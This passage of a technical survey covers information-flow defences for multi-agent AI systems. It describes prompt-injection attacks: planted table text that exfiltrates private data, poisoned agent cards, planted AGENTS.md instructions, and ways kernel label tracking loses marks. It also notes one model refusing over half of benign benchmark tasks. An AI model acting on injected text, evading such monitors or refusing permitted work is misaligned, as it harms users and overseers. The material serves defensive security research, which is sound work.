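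Separate interpreters stop some attacks on groups of agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar system whose SQL agent can read a private table only when a privileged user is asking. An attacker without that privilege plants text in a public table. When a privileged user's question leads the SQL agent to that text, the agent fetches the private data and gets the parent agent to have it emailed out. Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack.

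This attack works only if the SQL agent makes a query that its task did not call for. A CaMeL planner writes its queries before it sees any results, so the planted text cannot add one. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the attack against separate CaMeL agents, it failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered every ordinary question. Five trials are weak evidence, since an attack that worked 40% of the time would fail all five about 8% of the time. The argument from CaMeL's design is stronger, but that design doesn't help in the job-applicant case, where the user had asked for the sensitive data and the agents were already passing it along.

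### Why secure agents don't add up to a secure system

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the failure is general. They model a system as M = (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H is a tree showing which agent may call which, and T is the set of tools. The proof relies on an *expressivity assumption* with two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some user instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
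- For any agent and any two of its tools, some user instruction makes the agent call one with any given arguments, then call the other with arguments that depend on the result. The two tools may be the same, and child agents count as tools.

The claim is that a system with at least two agents and at least one tool whose results are untrusted lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent individually has it. Because the agents form a tree, any agent that can use such a tool has a child or a parent.

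If an agent has a child agent, there is some instruction that makes the parent call a tool that returns untrusted data and then call the child with an instruction that depends on the result. The child's plan then depends on that data.

If the agent has a parent, the parent can ask it to call the tool and return the result. By the second part of the assumption, some instruction makes the parent do this and then call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on the result. The agent's second plan then depends on untrusted data.

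The paper calls the assumption mild, which is true for general-purpose agents. Microsoft's travel example already does what the second part requires. But the proof also needs the tool's result to enter the text that the child's planner reads and to be rich enough to carry new instructions. If the tool could return only "yes" or "no", the parent's plan could list both possible messages in advance, and the definition of control-flow integrity would permit that. A company could also avoid the proof's conclusion by limiting its agents to a few fixed message templates, but it would lose the flexibility that led it to use agents.

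The proof shows that at least one instruction breaks control-flow integrity, but not how often this happens or whether it does harm. A child agent's model might read an injected instruction and ignore it, but the system would still lack control-flow integrity because its safety would depend on the model's judgement.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

The repair, *multi-CaMeL*, gives every call to a child agent two arguments. `message` holds the instruction for the child's planner, and `variables` holds data that the planner doesn't see. The invoice plan becomes:

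```
invoice = mail_agent(
    message="Find the latest invoice from Acme Supplies.",
    variables={})
payments_agent(
    message="Pay the invoice in the variable 'invoice'.",
    variables={"invoice": invoice})
```

The payments agent's planner writes a plan from the message alone. When the plan runs, it fetches the invoice with the `get_variable` tool, and the quarantined model can extract the account number.

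A prompt tells the parent's planner to use the channels this way, but the security comes from the interpreter, which enforces two rules:

- `message` must not depend on any tool's output.
- Values in `variables` keep their capability labels and provenance when they cross to the child.

The rule on messages is enough for control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the parent's plan, and that plan determines every message to a child, so each child's planner receives only trusted text. If every call is replaced with the child's plan, and this is repeated down the tree, the result is a single plan for the whole system that no untrusted text has influenced.

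This rule is stricter than an integrity label would require, because it also bars trusted results. If the parent looks up a payment limit in a verified contract, it still has to pass the limit as a variable.

The rule also depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency. Multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw with untaken branches that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter, so a message built from a mislabelled variable could pass the check when it should fail. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop because it does not retry failed runs.

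### What untrusted data can still do

As with a single CaMeL agent, untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs. If the plan tells the payments agent to pay when the invoice says "due" and to wait otherwise, whoever wrote the invoice decides whether the agent pays. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering* and describes it in agents that operate a screen, where a fake button can make the agent take a dangerous branch that its plan already allows. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) concludes that such agents need checks on their data as well as their control flow. Multi-CaMeL does not meet Garby and colleagues' stricter security property, which doesn't let untrusted input change an agent's visible actions at all.

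Untrusted data can also fill in the arguments. In the repaired invoice plan, the attacker's account number reaches the payments agent through `variables`, and the agent pays it without departing from its plan.

Only the rule on labels can prevent this. If the account number reaches the payments agent still labelled (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}), then ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ holds, and a policy that requires a trusted account number will refuse the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a system *CaMeL-secure* under a set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and enforces those policies on every tool call. If labels are preserved, each agent can enforce the policies on its own calls. A child's answer also needs its label, because the parent may pass the answer to the next child.

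### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

To measure the defence, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 35 attack goals. They divided the tools in each area among two to four child agents and added a parent. The banking tools, for example, went to a transactions agent, a files agent and an account agent. Undefended models completed about 68% of the tasks in both versions, so splitting the work did not make the tasks harder overall.

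Each model faced 949 attack cases in each set-up. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeL agents | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

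Separate interpreters removed nearly all the successful attacks. The rates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro imply nine successes in 4,745 runs, all by boundary laundering. AgentDojo's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary between agents, so the low count is weak evidence about an attacker who knows the weakness. GPT-5.5 had no successful attacks even without a defence, but the authors warn against reading this as immunity to stronger attacks.

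The team measured the drop in completed tasks on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which a parent agent directs four child agents. They left out 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the data those tasks need does not exist. In the next table, "separate" means separate CaMeL agents and "multi" means multi-CaMeL.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: none | separate | multi | MultiAgentDojo: none | separate | multi |
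|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| average | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

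On AssetOpsBench, giving each agent its own CaMeL interpreter lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and switching from that to multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the first step lowered scores by 13.4 points and the second by 0.85. The paper calls the additional drop from multi-CaMeL modest, which fits AssetOpsBench better than MultiAgentDojo, where the drop averaged nearly nine points and reached 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the individual figures have a margin of error of seven to ten points, so small differences between them mean little.

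Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo figures are low because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when no attack was present. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when a result shows that it needs one. Planners also have to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the team added that format to every tool description.

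When a child agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the parent continued its fixed plan using that data. A label would not catch this, because data from a trusted source can still be for the wrong machine or dates.

### The tests did not use the labels

All these experiments ran without data-flow policies. The stated reason is that any choice would have been arbitrary and would have shaped the results. The tests therefore never checked the labels on `variables`, and the attack figures would probably be the same if multi-CaMeL had dropped all of them. Even the rule on messages would still work, because `get_variable` is a tool and the interpreter bars tool output from messages whatever its label.

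One of the published runs shows a remaining risk. A user asked the system to look at Dora's website, invite her to Slack and send her feedback on the site, which contained an injected instruction. With separate CaMeL agents, the parent pasted the page into its message to the Slack agent, which followed the instruction and sent someone else a link. With multi-CaMeL, a similar injection failed, but the system took Dora's email address from the page and sent the Slack invitation there. If an attacker had replaced the address, the system would have invited the attacker unless a policy checked the address's label and blocked the invitation.

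Turning policies on would block more tasks. SPA, which did enforce its stored labels, rejected about half of its plans. Labels also spread as agents exchange results. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulation, an agent that receives sensitive data stays marked as sensitive for the rest of the task. They counted the tool calls that introduced this mark or ran under it.

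In a task of 20 calls, four of them sensitive, split among five agents, sending results through a central agent raised this share by about five percentage points compared with linking the agents that needed each other's results directly. Adding agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive calls to only a few of them. No arrangement removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to declassify data. Multi-CaMeL's parent should do better than their central agent because it labels each variable separately, so it can pass on Acme's invoice without becoming untrusted itself. The payments agent would still have to refuse the account number until someone endorsed it.

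### When the child belongs to another organisation

The guarantee covers agents in a tree, where each child has one parent and every message is a call or a reply. An agent with several parents could remember untrusted text from one call and use it in the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest starting it afresh for each new parent. They leave open how to protect agents that exchange messages as peers or share a message queue or memory.

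An agent tree that crosses into another company has a more basic problem, because the argument for multi-CaMeL depends on every agent having control-flow integrity. Agents from different companies can delegate work through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the caller learns nothing about its tools, memory, model or plan. An A2A message can combine text with structured data, so a parent agent could put its instruction in one part and its variables in another, but it cannot check that the remote planner reads only the instruction.

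The parent's planner is also exposed to prompt injection. Control-flow integrity assumes that tool descriptions are trusted, but an outside agent's description comes from its agent card, a file the other company writes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, an attacker can hide instructions in a card's descriptions and example prompts, so clients should treat cards as untrusted input. A signature shows who published a card, but the publisher may be the attacker. It is safer for the parent's company to write its own description of each outside agent and give the planner that instead.

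When the outside agent is the parent, the company's payments agent should not treat it as its user. A supplier's agent may ask whether an invoice has been paid, but it has no right to order a payment. Neither authentication nor signed authorisation is enough to make a request safe. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that a message from a verified sender can still contain malicious instructions, and *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) notes that a compromised signer can supply false claims that satisfy the policy. The payments agent could match outside messages to a short list of permitted requests and treat everything else in them as data.

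DStar's category names would let two companies refer to the same label, but the recipient could still apply it differently. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the permission correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, an outside agent might translate {Alice, Bob} into "confidential" and show the account number to its whole finance team. The parent can enforce its reader list only before the data leaves, by withholding anything the other company's staff may not see.

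The parent can join a minimum label to whatever the outside agent returns, as a client can with a tool server's results. Suppose the company's bank runs an agent that confirms who owns an account. The company could accept the agent's answer as an endorsement of Acme's account number, but not of the amount due. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish a source that may supply evidence from one that may authorise a change, and they warn that summaries can blur this distinction. If a child agent condenses the bank's answer to "Acme's invoice is verified", the next agent may treat the amount as verified too.

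## Tracking label-unaware programs from the kernel

Agents also pass work to ordinary programs that have no code for labels. Suppose the invoice agent starts a shell script that copies Acme's account number from the email into `new_accounts.csv`. The next morning the payment program, which the agent did not start, opens the file. No application carries a label from one step to the next, but every step goes through the Linux kernel, which starts the script, writes the file and opens it again.

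Flume and HiStar could track this flow, but only for programs running under Flume's monitor or on HiStar itself. Newer tools use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into an ordinary Linux kernel to run when chosen events occur. An eBPF program attached to a Linux security hook, a point where the kernel checks whether an operation may proceed, can log or refuse the operation (*LSM BPF Programs*, Linux kernel documentation).

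### How a label spreads

*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes CamQuery, a Linux module that passes labels along as data moves. If one process reads a confidential file and writes a second file, and another process reads the second file and opens a network connection, the label reaches the connection. An earlier system searched the recorded history before each transmission, which took at least 21 milliseconds and grew slower as the history grew. With CamQuery, the kernel only has to check the label at the connection.

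Two 2026 tools apply the idea to agents. In *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a label is a number that identifies one exchange with a language model. The tool detects each exchange by reading the agent's messages just before encryption. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single mark, which means a monitored agent may have influenced the marked process or file.

| Event | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
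|---|---|---|
| a process starts another | the child inherits the label | the child inherits the mark |
| a process writes a file | the file takes the label | the file takes the mark if the write succeeds |
| a process reads a file | the process takes the label on opening the file | the process takes the mark once it has read some data |
| a process runs a program file | the process takes the file's label | the process keeps any mark it has |
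| a process sends a network message | the label passes through the connection to the receiver | no effect |
| a child process ends | no effect | the parent takes the child's mark |

Under either set of rules, the script inherits the agent's label, `new_accounts.csv` takes it from the script, and the payment program takes it from the file. The label shows that the agent was involved, but not whether the account number came from an accountant's request or a stranger's email. To use it as an integrity label, the company would have to treat everything the agent writes as untrusted.

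Agent-Warden also misses some routes between programs, including pipes, network connections and memory-mapped files. If an accountant runs `cat new_accounts.csv | sort > sorted.csv`, the `cat` process takes the mark, but the data reaches `sort` through a pipe, so `sorted.csv` has no mark.

### A renamed file and a delayed reader

Cui and colleagues tested Agent-Warden on a case much like the payment file. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script on the same machine, which the agent had not started, read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. Langfuse, a tool that records the events an agent's application reports, had no record connecting that log to the agent. Agent-Warden connected them because it attaches the mark to the file's *inode*, the kernel's record of the file, which stays the same when the name changes.

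The team ran the test 30 times for each combination of two machines and two ways of storing the marks, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs. Because the team had scripted the chain in advance, this result shows that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how many real attacks they would trace. A workload that repeatedly started processes and read, wrote and renamed files took 0.2% to 3.5% longer with Agent-Warden running.

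In Bao and colleagues' test of a longer delay, an agent created a malicious script and scheduled it with cron, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. Cron later ran the script outside the agent's process tree, and the script opened a connection that gave an attacker control of a shell. AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. In a second case, an agent planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and an agent in a later session followed it. Here, AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often its labels are wrong or missing.

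### How long the label lasts

Agent-Warden keeps a file's mark only as long as the file's inode stays in memory. When memory runs short, the kernel can discard inodes that no program is using. When it later reloads a discarded inode from disk, the file is unchanged but no longer has its mark.

| Event | Effect on the mark |
|---|---|
| a program renames the file | it stays |
| a program copies the file with ordinary reads and writes | it spreads to the copy |
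| the kernel discards the inode from memory | it disappears |
| the machine restarts | all marks disappear |
| someone copies the file to another machine | the copy arrives without it |

Each of these losses breaks the round-trip condition, because Agent-Warden treats an unmarked file as one that no agent has influenced. An attacker might cause such a loss by having the agent open enough other files to fill the kernel's memory. AgentLoupe's labels are also in kernel memory, so a restart erases them, although its event log remains on disk.

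The kernel deletes an inode's mark along with the inode, according to eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_INODE_STORAGE*, so a new file can't inherit a deleted file's mark.

Extended attributes could preserve labels across a restart. Since Linux 6.15, an eBPF program can write attributes whose names begin with `security.bpf.`, according to eBPF Docs' *KFunc bpf_set_dentry_xattr*. But the program can't label a new file until other programs can already open it, which leaves the file briefly unlabeled. Windsor (2026) proposes, in the July patch series *bpf: add bpf_init_inode_xattr kfunc for atomic inode labeling*, letting eBPF programs set the label while the kernel creates the file, as older Linux security modules already do.

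*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) describes how CamFlow, the recording system underneath CamQuery, can connect the histories of two machines that exchange data over a network. Both machines record each packet's addresses, ports and sequence numbers, so an investigator can match the packets one machine sent with those the other received. This requires CamFlow on both machines, and matching is harder if equipment between them rewrites addresses.

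### From recording flows to blocking them

AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden only record what happens, so they could help the company find out how it ended up paying Acme's impostor, but they would not stop the payment.

*ActPlane* can stop it, because its kernel program checks rules as well as spreading labels. A rule can block an operation, kill the process responsible or just notify the agent. One for unverified accounts might look roughly like this:

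```
source UNVERIFIED = file "/finance/new_accounts.csv"
rule no-unverified-payments:
  block connect "bank.example" if UNVERIFIED
  because "Bob must verify these accounts first."
```

If the payment program runs under ActPlane, reading the file gives it the label `UNVERIFIED`, and the kernel then refuses its connection to the bank. Because labels only accumulate, the program also can't connect to pay verified suppliers until someone restarts it or clears the label. Labels record past events, so a rule can also depend on the order of those events. For example, a rule can stop an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since its last edit.

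Agents can write these rules themselves. The ActPlane team went through the instruction files of 64 software projects and collected 607 rules that a kernel could enforce. An agent running on GPT-5.5 translated all of them into ActPlane's language. An agent can add restrictions while it works, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

To test enforcement, the team took 38 of the rules and generated five runs for each, three that broke the rule and two that obeyed it. Some violations were direct tool calls, while others happened inside a script or an apparently harmless file. A violation counted as corrected if the agent went on to comply.

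| Defence | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Errors on compliant runs, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| a language model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| text patterns check each tool call | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane, without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's advantage came mostly from the scripts and disguised files, which checks on tool calls can't follow. All the systems performed about equally on direct violations. Without its explanations, ActPlane still detected about three quarters of the violations, but the agent received only an error message and complied in fewer than a third of those cases.

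A second test used 361 workplace tasks that invite unsafe actions. Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these cases. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 cases it did not prevent were changes inside a separate service, such as a database, which the kernel hooks did not cover. An agent could similarly escape a rule about files by saving Acme's number through a database server.

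ActPlane's check on connections also depends on timing, and comes too early if the payment program connects to the bank before reading `new_accounts.csv`. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by also checking each time a program sends data. A person marks files as "allow", "deny" or "no egress", and any process that reads a "no egress" file loses access to the network. The restriction also spreads through pipes and local connections between programs, which Agent-Warden does not track.

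ContractWarden passed all 570 runs of 19 security tests. ActPlane fully passed nine of the 19 in single runs, though the tests came from ContractWarden's own design goals. The two teams' speed figures look very different because the workloads differ:

| Workload | ActPlane | ContractWarden |
|---|---|---|
| replay of an agent's work, 32 rules | 1.9% slower | – |
| building the Linux kernel, up to 100 rules | up to 8.4% slower | – |
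| constant file access, virtual machine | 33% to 61% slower | 12% to 13% slower |
| constant file access, physical machine | 137% to 179% slower | 36% to 62% slower |

The large percentages come from programs that do almost nothing except open and read files. In one such test, ContractWarden added about a quarter of a microsecond each time a program opened, read and closed a file, which is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a language model.

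To block bad operations, the kernel must also be able to tell them from good ones, and it may lack the information to do so. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied attacks on an agent's own memory, instructions and settings. A malicious update can come from the same process, change the same file and use the same operation as a legitimate one. Existing file controls either left attackers another way to make the change or blocked legitimate updates too, and detectors flagged much of the agents' normal activity. They conclude that the operating system can observe enough of the activity but lacks the context to decide which updates are legitimate.

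### One marked file, 50 marked outputs

Suppose a reporting program opens `new_accounts.csv` at 1 a.m. to count new suppliers, then writes 50 reports on travel, rent and other unrelated matters. Because the kernel marks whole processes, all 50 reports get the mark. If ten other programs each read one of these reports and then write 50 files, another 500 files get it.

This is *over-tainting*, a form of label creep. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) calls the same problem in recording systems *dependence explosion*. Agent-Warden's rule for ending processes makes it worse, because a marked child also marks its parent. ContractWarden omits that rule.

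A recording tool with this problem gives investigators 50 false leads, whereas a blocking tool might stop 50 legitimate jobs. Each remedy below reduces the false marks but can cause the tool to miss a real flow.

| Remedy | Effect on the 50 reports | A flow it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| labels expire after 12 hours | the marks disappear by the afternoon | an account number saved at 5 p.m. and paid at 8 a.m. |
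| labels weaken at each step | the marks are weaker than the original file's | a number that passes through many copies |
| each new prompt starts a new label | none, as the program receives no prompts | text from an earlier prompt that still influences the model |
| labels follow only chosen kinds of operation | none, unless the rules ignore reading files | data that moves by an ignored route |
| labels stay within one unit of a program's work | no report takes the mark | a value the program remembers from one unit to the next |
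| each report gets a fresh, unmarked process | no report takes the mark | a value that a marked parent passes to the new process |

Expiry is a poor defence against an attacker, who can schedule the malicious step for after the label expires. AgentLoupe offers it as an option for reducing noise. *After the Breach* (2024) attributes another approach, weakening labels, to a system called Morse. Like MemLineage's influence scores, this approach is vulnerable to an attacker who adds steps.

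AgentLoupe's session guards lose less information. They stop a label from replacing a newer one or one from another session, and they log each refused transfer as a link between the two labels. An investigator can follow that link, but a blocking tool that checked only the current label would miss it.

CamQuery lets a developer choose which operations spread a label. This works well when the developer knows that a route carries only harmless data, but an attacker who learns which routes the rules ignore can use them.

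Dividing a program's work into units targets the cause more directly. BEEP and ProTracer, two older recording systems, treat each pass through a program's main loop as a unit, so they link a report only to what the program read during that pass. The result is correct only if the program keeps nothing from one pass to the next.

If each report runs in its own process, the kernel prevents it from reading another report's memory. *ActPlane* suggests starting a fresh subprocess to clear accumulated labels. The safest arrangement is for an unlabeled parent process to start one process for each report and a separate one to count new suppliers, so that only the counting process opens `new_accounts.csv`. At the speeds measured for ActPlane with 100 rules, starting 50 processes would take about 20 milliseconds, so the main effort would be rewriting the reporting program.

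## What a guarantee across several programs has to assume

By the time a company pays Acme, the account number may have passed through an interpreter, a database, a shell script and a second agent. Each crossing can have its own protection, but the company also needs to know what those protections guarantee together, from the email to the payment.

### From one crossing to a whole path

Suppose a value makes n crossings. Let ℓ₀ be its label at the start and ℓᵢ its label after crossing i. If every crossing satisfies the round-trip condition, then

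ℓ₀ ⊑ ℓ₁ ⊑ … ⊑ ℓₙ

and ℓ₀ ⊑ ℓₙ follows, because ⊑ is transitive. As with a single crossing, any value that passes the payment check would also have passed with its original label.

The argument also covers programs that combine values between crossings, as long as each output gets at least the join of its inputs' labels.

A single crossing that violates the condition is enough to break the guarantee. If the account number enters the third crossing labeled untrusted and leaves it labeled trusted, the payment program will receive it as trusted even if every later crossing satisfies the condition.

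### A script that drops the labels

Suppose an accountant's script reads `new_accounts.csv`, labelled (untrusted, {Alice, Bob}), and `rates.csv`, labelled (trusted, {Bob, Carol}). It writes `payments.csv` without a label. The company can repair the chain in any of these ways:

- *Confine the script.* Under Flume, the script has to take on the restrictions of both files before it reads them, and it can then write only to places at least as restricted.
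- *Join everything the script could have read.* The company runs the script in a sandbox that contains only those two files and labels the output (untrusted, {Bob}).
- *Assign the worst label*, (untrusted, nobody).

Confinement also covers outputs that nobody expected, such as a temporary file. The join is only as precise as the sandbox, because it includes the label of every file in it. If the sandbox contains the whole finance directory, one untrusted file there makes every output untrusted. Giving every output the worst possible label requires no knowledge of the script, but then nobody is allowed to read the result.

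Inspecting `payments.csv` is no substitute for these methods, because a stranger's account number looks like any other.

### What the company has to trust at each hop

| Hop | What has to work correctly |
|---|---|
| email to agent | the email reader that assigns the first label |
| agent's input to its output | the interpreter, including its treatment of branches that do not run |
| agent to vendor table | the code that stores the label with the value, and any signing key |
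| vendor table to script | the database engine or filter that returns the label |
| script to its output file | the kernel, and the sandbox's list of files |
| one machine to another | the software that translates labels, and the keys on both machines |
| file to payment | the monitor that checks the label, and the policy it applies |

The language model is not in the table because the guarantee should hold whatever the model does. The payment program can also be left out, as long as it can reach the bank only through the monitor.

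### Noninterference

The transitivity argument compares only labels, so it depends on each label covering everything that influenced the value. This was false for the CaMeL variable that revealed a secret through an untaken branch. A stronger property, *noninterference*, concerns the influence itself.

Take an observer who may see only data whose labels may flow to n. Write x ~ₙ x′ if two inputs differ only in data that this observer may not see. A system P has noninterference if, for every n,

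x ~ₙ x′ implies P(x) ~ₙ P(x′)

For confidentiality, the guarantee is that changing a secret never changes anything public, and for integrity, that changing untrusted data never changes anything trusted. For example, if the company replaced Acme's email with a different one, every payment instruction marked "trusted" would have to stay the same.

Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume. In the model, each process has a user half, which may run any code, and a kernel half, which follows fixed rules for sending messages, changing labels, creating tags and starting processes. They relaxed the definition of noninterference so that a process holding t⁻ may release data tagged t, and proved that information can't get out except through such a process.

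If the system numbers processes in order, those numbers can leak a secret. A program can encode the secret as a number k and start k processes. An outside program that starts one process before these and one after can work out k from the gap between its two process numbers. The model avoids this by choosing process numbers and tag names with a random function that also depends on the requesting process's labels.

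Because the names are random, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2^−ε, where the administrator chooses ε. For ε = 100 and up to 2⁸⁰ operations, each tag would need 320 bits. Krohn and Tromer consider this impractical and suggest using a keyed code, such as an HMAC, to generate the names.

The model of Flume leaves out the processor, caches, memory, disk and network hardware, any of which a program could use to send signals. The main result also excludes timing. The proof is by hand and covers the model, not Flume's code, so a programming error could still cause a leak.

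### How Asbestos leaks a secret

Krohn and Tromer argue that no correct implementation of Asbestos could have noninterference, because its kernel raises a program's label automatically when a message arrives. Suppose program P knows a secret and wants to send the bits "01" to program Q without contaminating Q:

1. Q starts two uncontaminated helpers, one for each bit.
2. P sends a message to the first helper, because the first bit is 0. The kernel contaminates that helper. P sends nothing to the second.
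3. After an agreed time, the second helper tells Q that it received nothing. This helper is still uncontaminated, so Q's label does not change.
4. Q records a 1 for the second bit and assumes a 0 for the first.

With 112 helpers, P could send Acme's 14-character account number in one round, at eight bits per character. Krohn and Tromer estimate that the channel could carry kilobits per second, because Asbestos starts event processes quickly. Dorothy Denning predicted leaks of this kind in 1976.

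The attack fails on HiStar and Flume because each helper has to choose its label before any message arrives. A helper that raises its label can't write to Q, and one that doesn't can't receive P's message.

According to Krohn and Tromer, tools that infer labels for unmodified programs have the same weakness as Asbestos. ActPlane and similar tools probably share it, because they also raise labels automatically. The weakness is more serious for confidentiality than for the Acme payment, because the channel works only if the receiver cooperates. A malicious program can arrange this cooperation to leak a secret, but an honest payment program has no reason to start helpers that decode an attacker's account number.

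### Noninterference for agents

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a definition for agents has to compare probabilities. It also has to allow for runs that stop because a check failed. Garby and colleagues use a property called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Suppose an observer sees "yes", "no" or nothing, with these probabilities:

| Secret | Yes | No | Run stops |
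|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The larger probability across the two rows is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". These add up to 1, and the property allows any total up to 1 because the two rows could then become identical if the agent never stopped. If the agent never stopped and answered "yes" with probability 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the larger probability of "no" would be 0.5, from B. The total would be 1.1, which violates the property.

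The two sets of answers can differ by at most the average probability of stopping, which is 0.1 here. An agent therefore reveals nothing if it never stops and can reveal more if it stops often, particularly if an attacker can make it try again.

Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that every program in their language has this property, even one that has a language model write code and then runs that code. They also proved that their interpreter follows the language's mathematical definition, which narrows the gap that Krohn and Tromer left between a formal model and working software.

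However, the proof assumes that all data sources are inside the program. A vendor table that other programs can edit is outside, so the guarantee ends when the agent saves the account number there.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes agents that write programs in Haskell, whose type system rejects code that breaks a policy. In one example, only a function that fetches records from a bibliography database can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`. The guarantee requires all the code around the agent to be in the same language. If a program saves a `Trusted Bib` to a file, a program in another language reads only text, without the type.

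Even if each program is proven secure, data passing between them also needs protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with agents that were individually secure but insecure when combined.

### Tools whose labels are missing

A company can't label all its tools at once, so *APPA* allows *partial labels*. A partial label is a pair (L, U), where L is the join of the known labels and U is the set of sources that still have none. Values combine like this:

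(L₁, U₁) ⊔ (L₂, U₂) = (L₁ ⊔ L₂, U₁ ∪ U₂)

When a check depends on a source in U, a registered function called a *cast* has to supply a label λ. The system accepts λ only if m ⊑ λ, where m is the cast's limit. Otherwise the check fails.

For a web search, the limit could be (untrusted, everyone), so even a faulty classifier could not mark a result as trusted. For the vendor table, the company might register a cast that looks up each account in Bob's log of phone calls. Its limit would have to be (trusted, {Alice, Bob}), since some accounts are verified.

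*APPA* proves that if every cast returns a label at least as strict as the true one, any check that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. The limits alone do not ensure that casts return such labels. If the vendor-table cast wrongly returns "trusted" for Acme's new number, it stays within its limit and the payment goes through.

The paper explicitly does not claim to guarantee general noninterference. Its guarantee does not cover covert and timing channels, incorrect tool descriptions or faulty casts. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA, and the agents completed 64% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Those runs repeat only 44 different tasks, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

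### When someone has to lift a label

*APPA* also shows that agents get stuck because once a label blocks a release, reading more data can never unblock it, since a join only adds restrictions. To proceed, the agent needs a missing label, a cleaned-up version of the data or a deliberate exception.

Exceptions create an opening for attackers, because an email that can't declassify the supplier list itself might lead an agent with that permission to do so. Under the rule of robust declassification, which Microsoft's policy for Teams also relies on, untrusted data must not trigger a release or determine what the agent releases or who receives it. The agent may send the list to the company's auditor if Bob asks, but it must refuse if the request comes from an email.

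Endorsement needs similar protection. In the language Garby and colleagues designed, an endorsed value also takes on the label of the decision that led to the endorsement. If untrusted text led the program to endorse a value, the value stays untrusted. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsement can't be used to leak secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

The amount of endorsed data matters too. Suppose a quarantined model sorts an email into one of four categories, and the agent endorses only the category. Whoever wrote the email then controls at most two bits (log₂ 4) of the endorsed data. An account number with eight unknown digits carries about 27 bits, enough to direct a payment to any account in that range.

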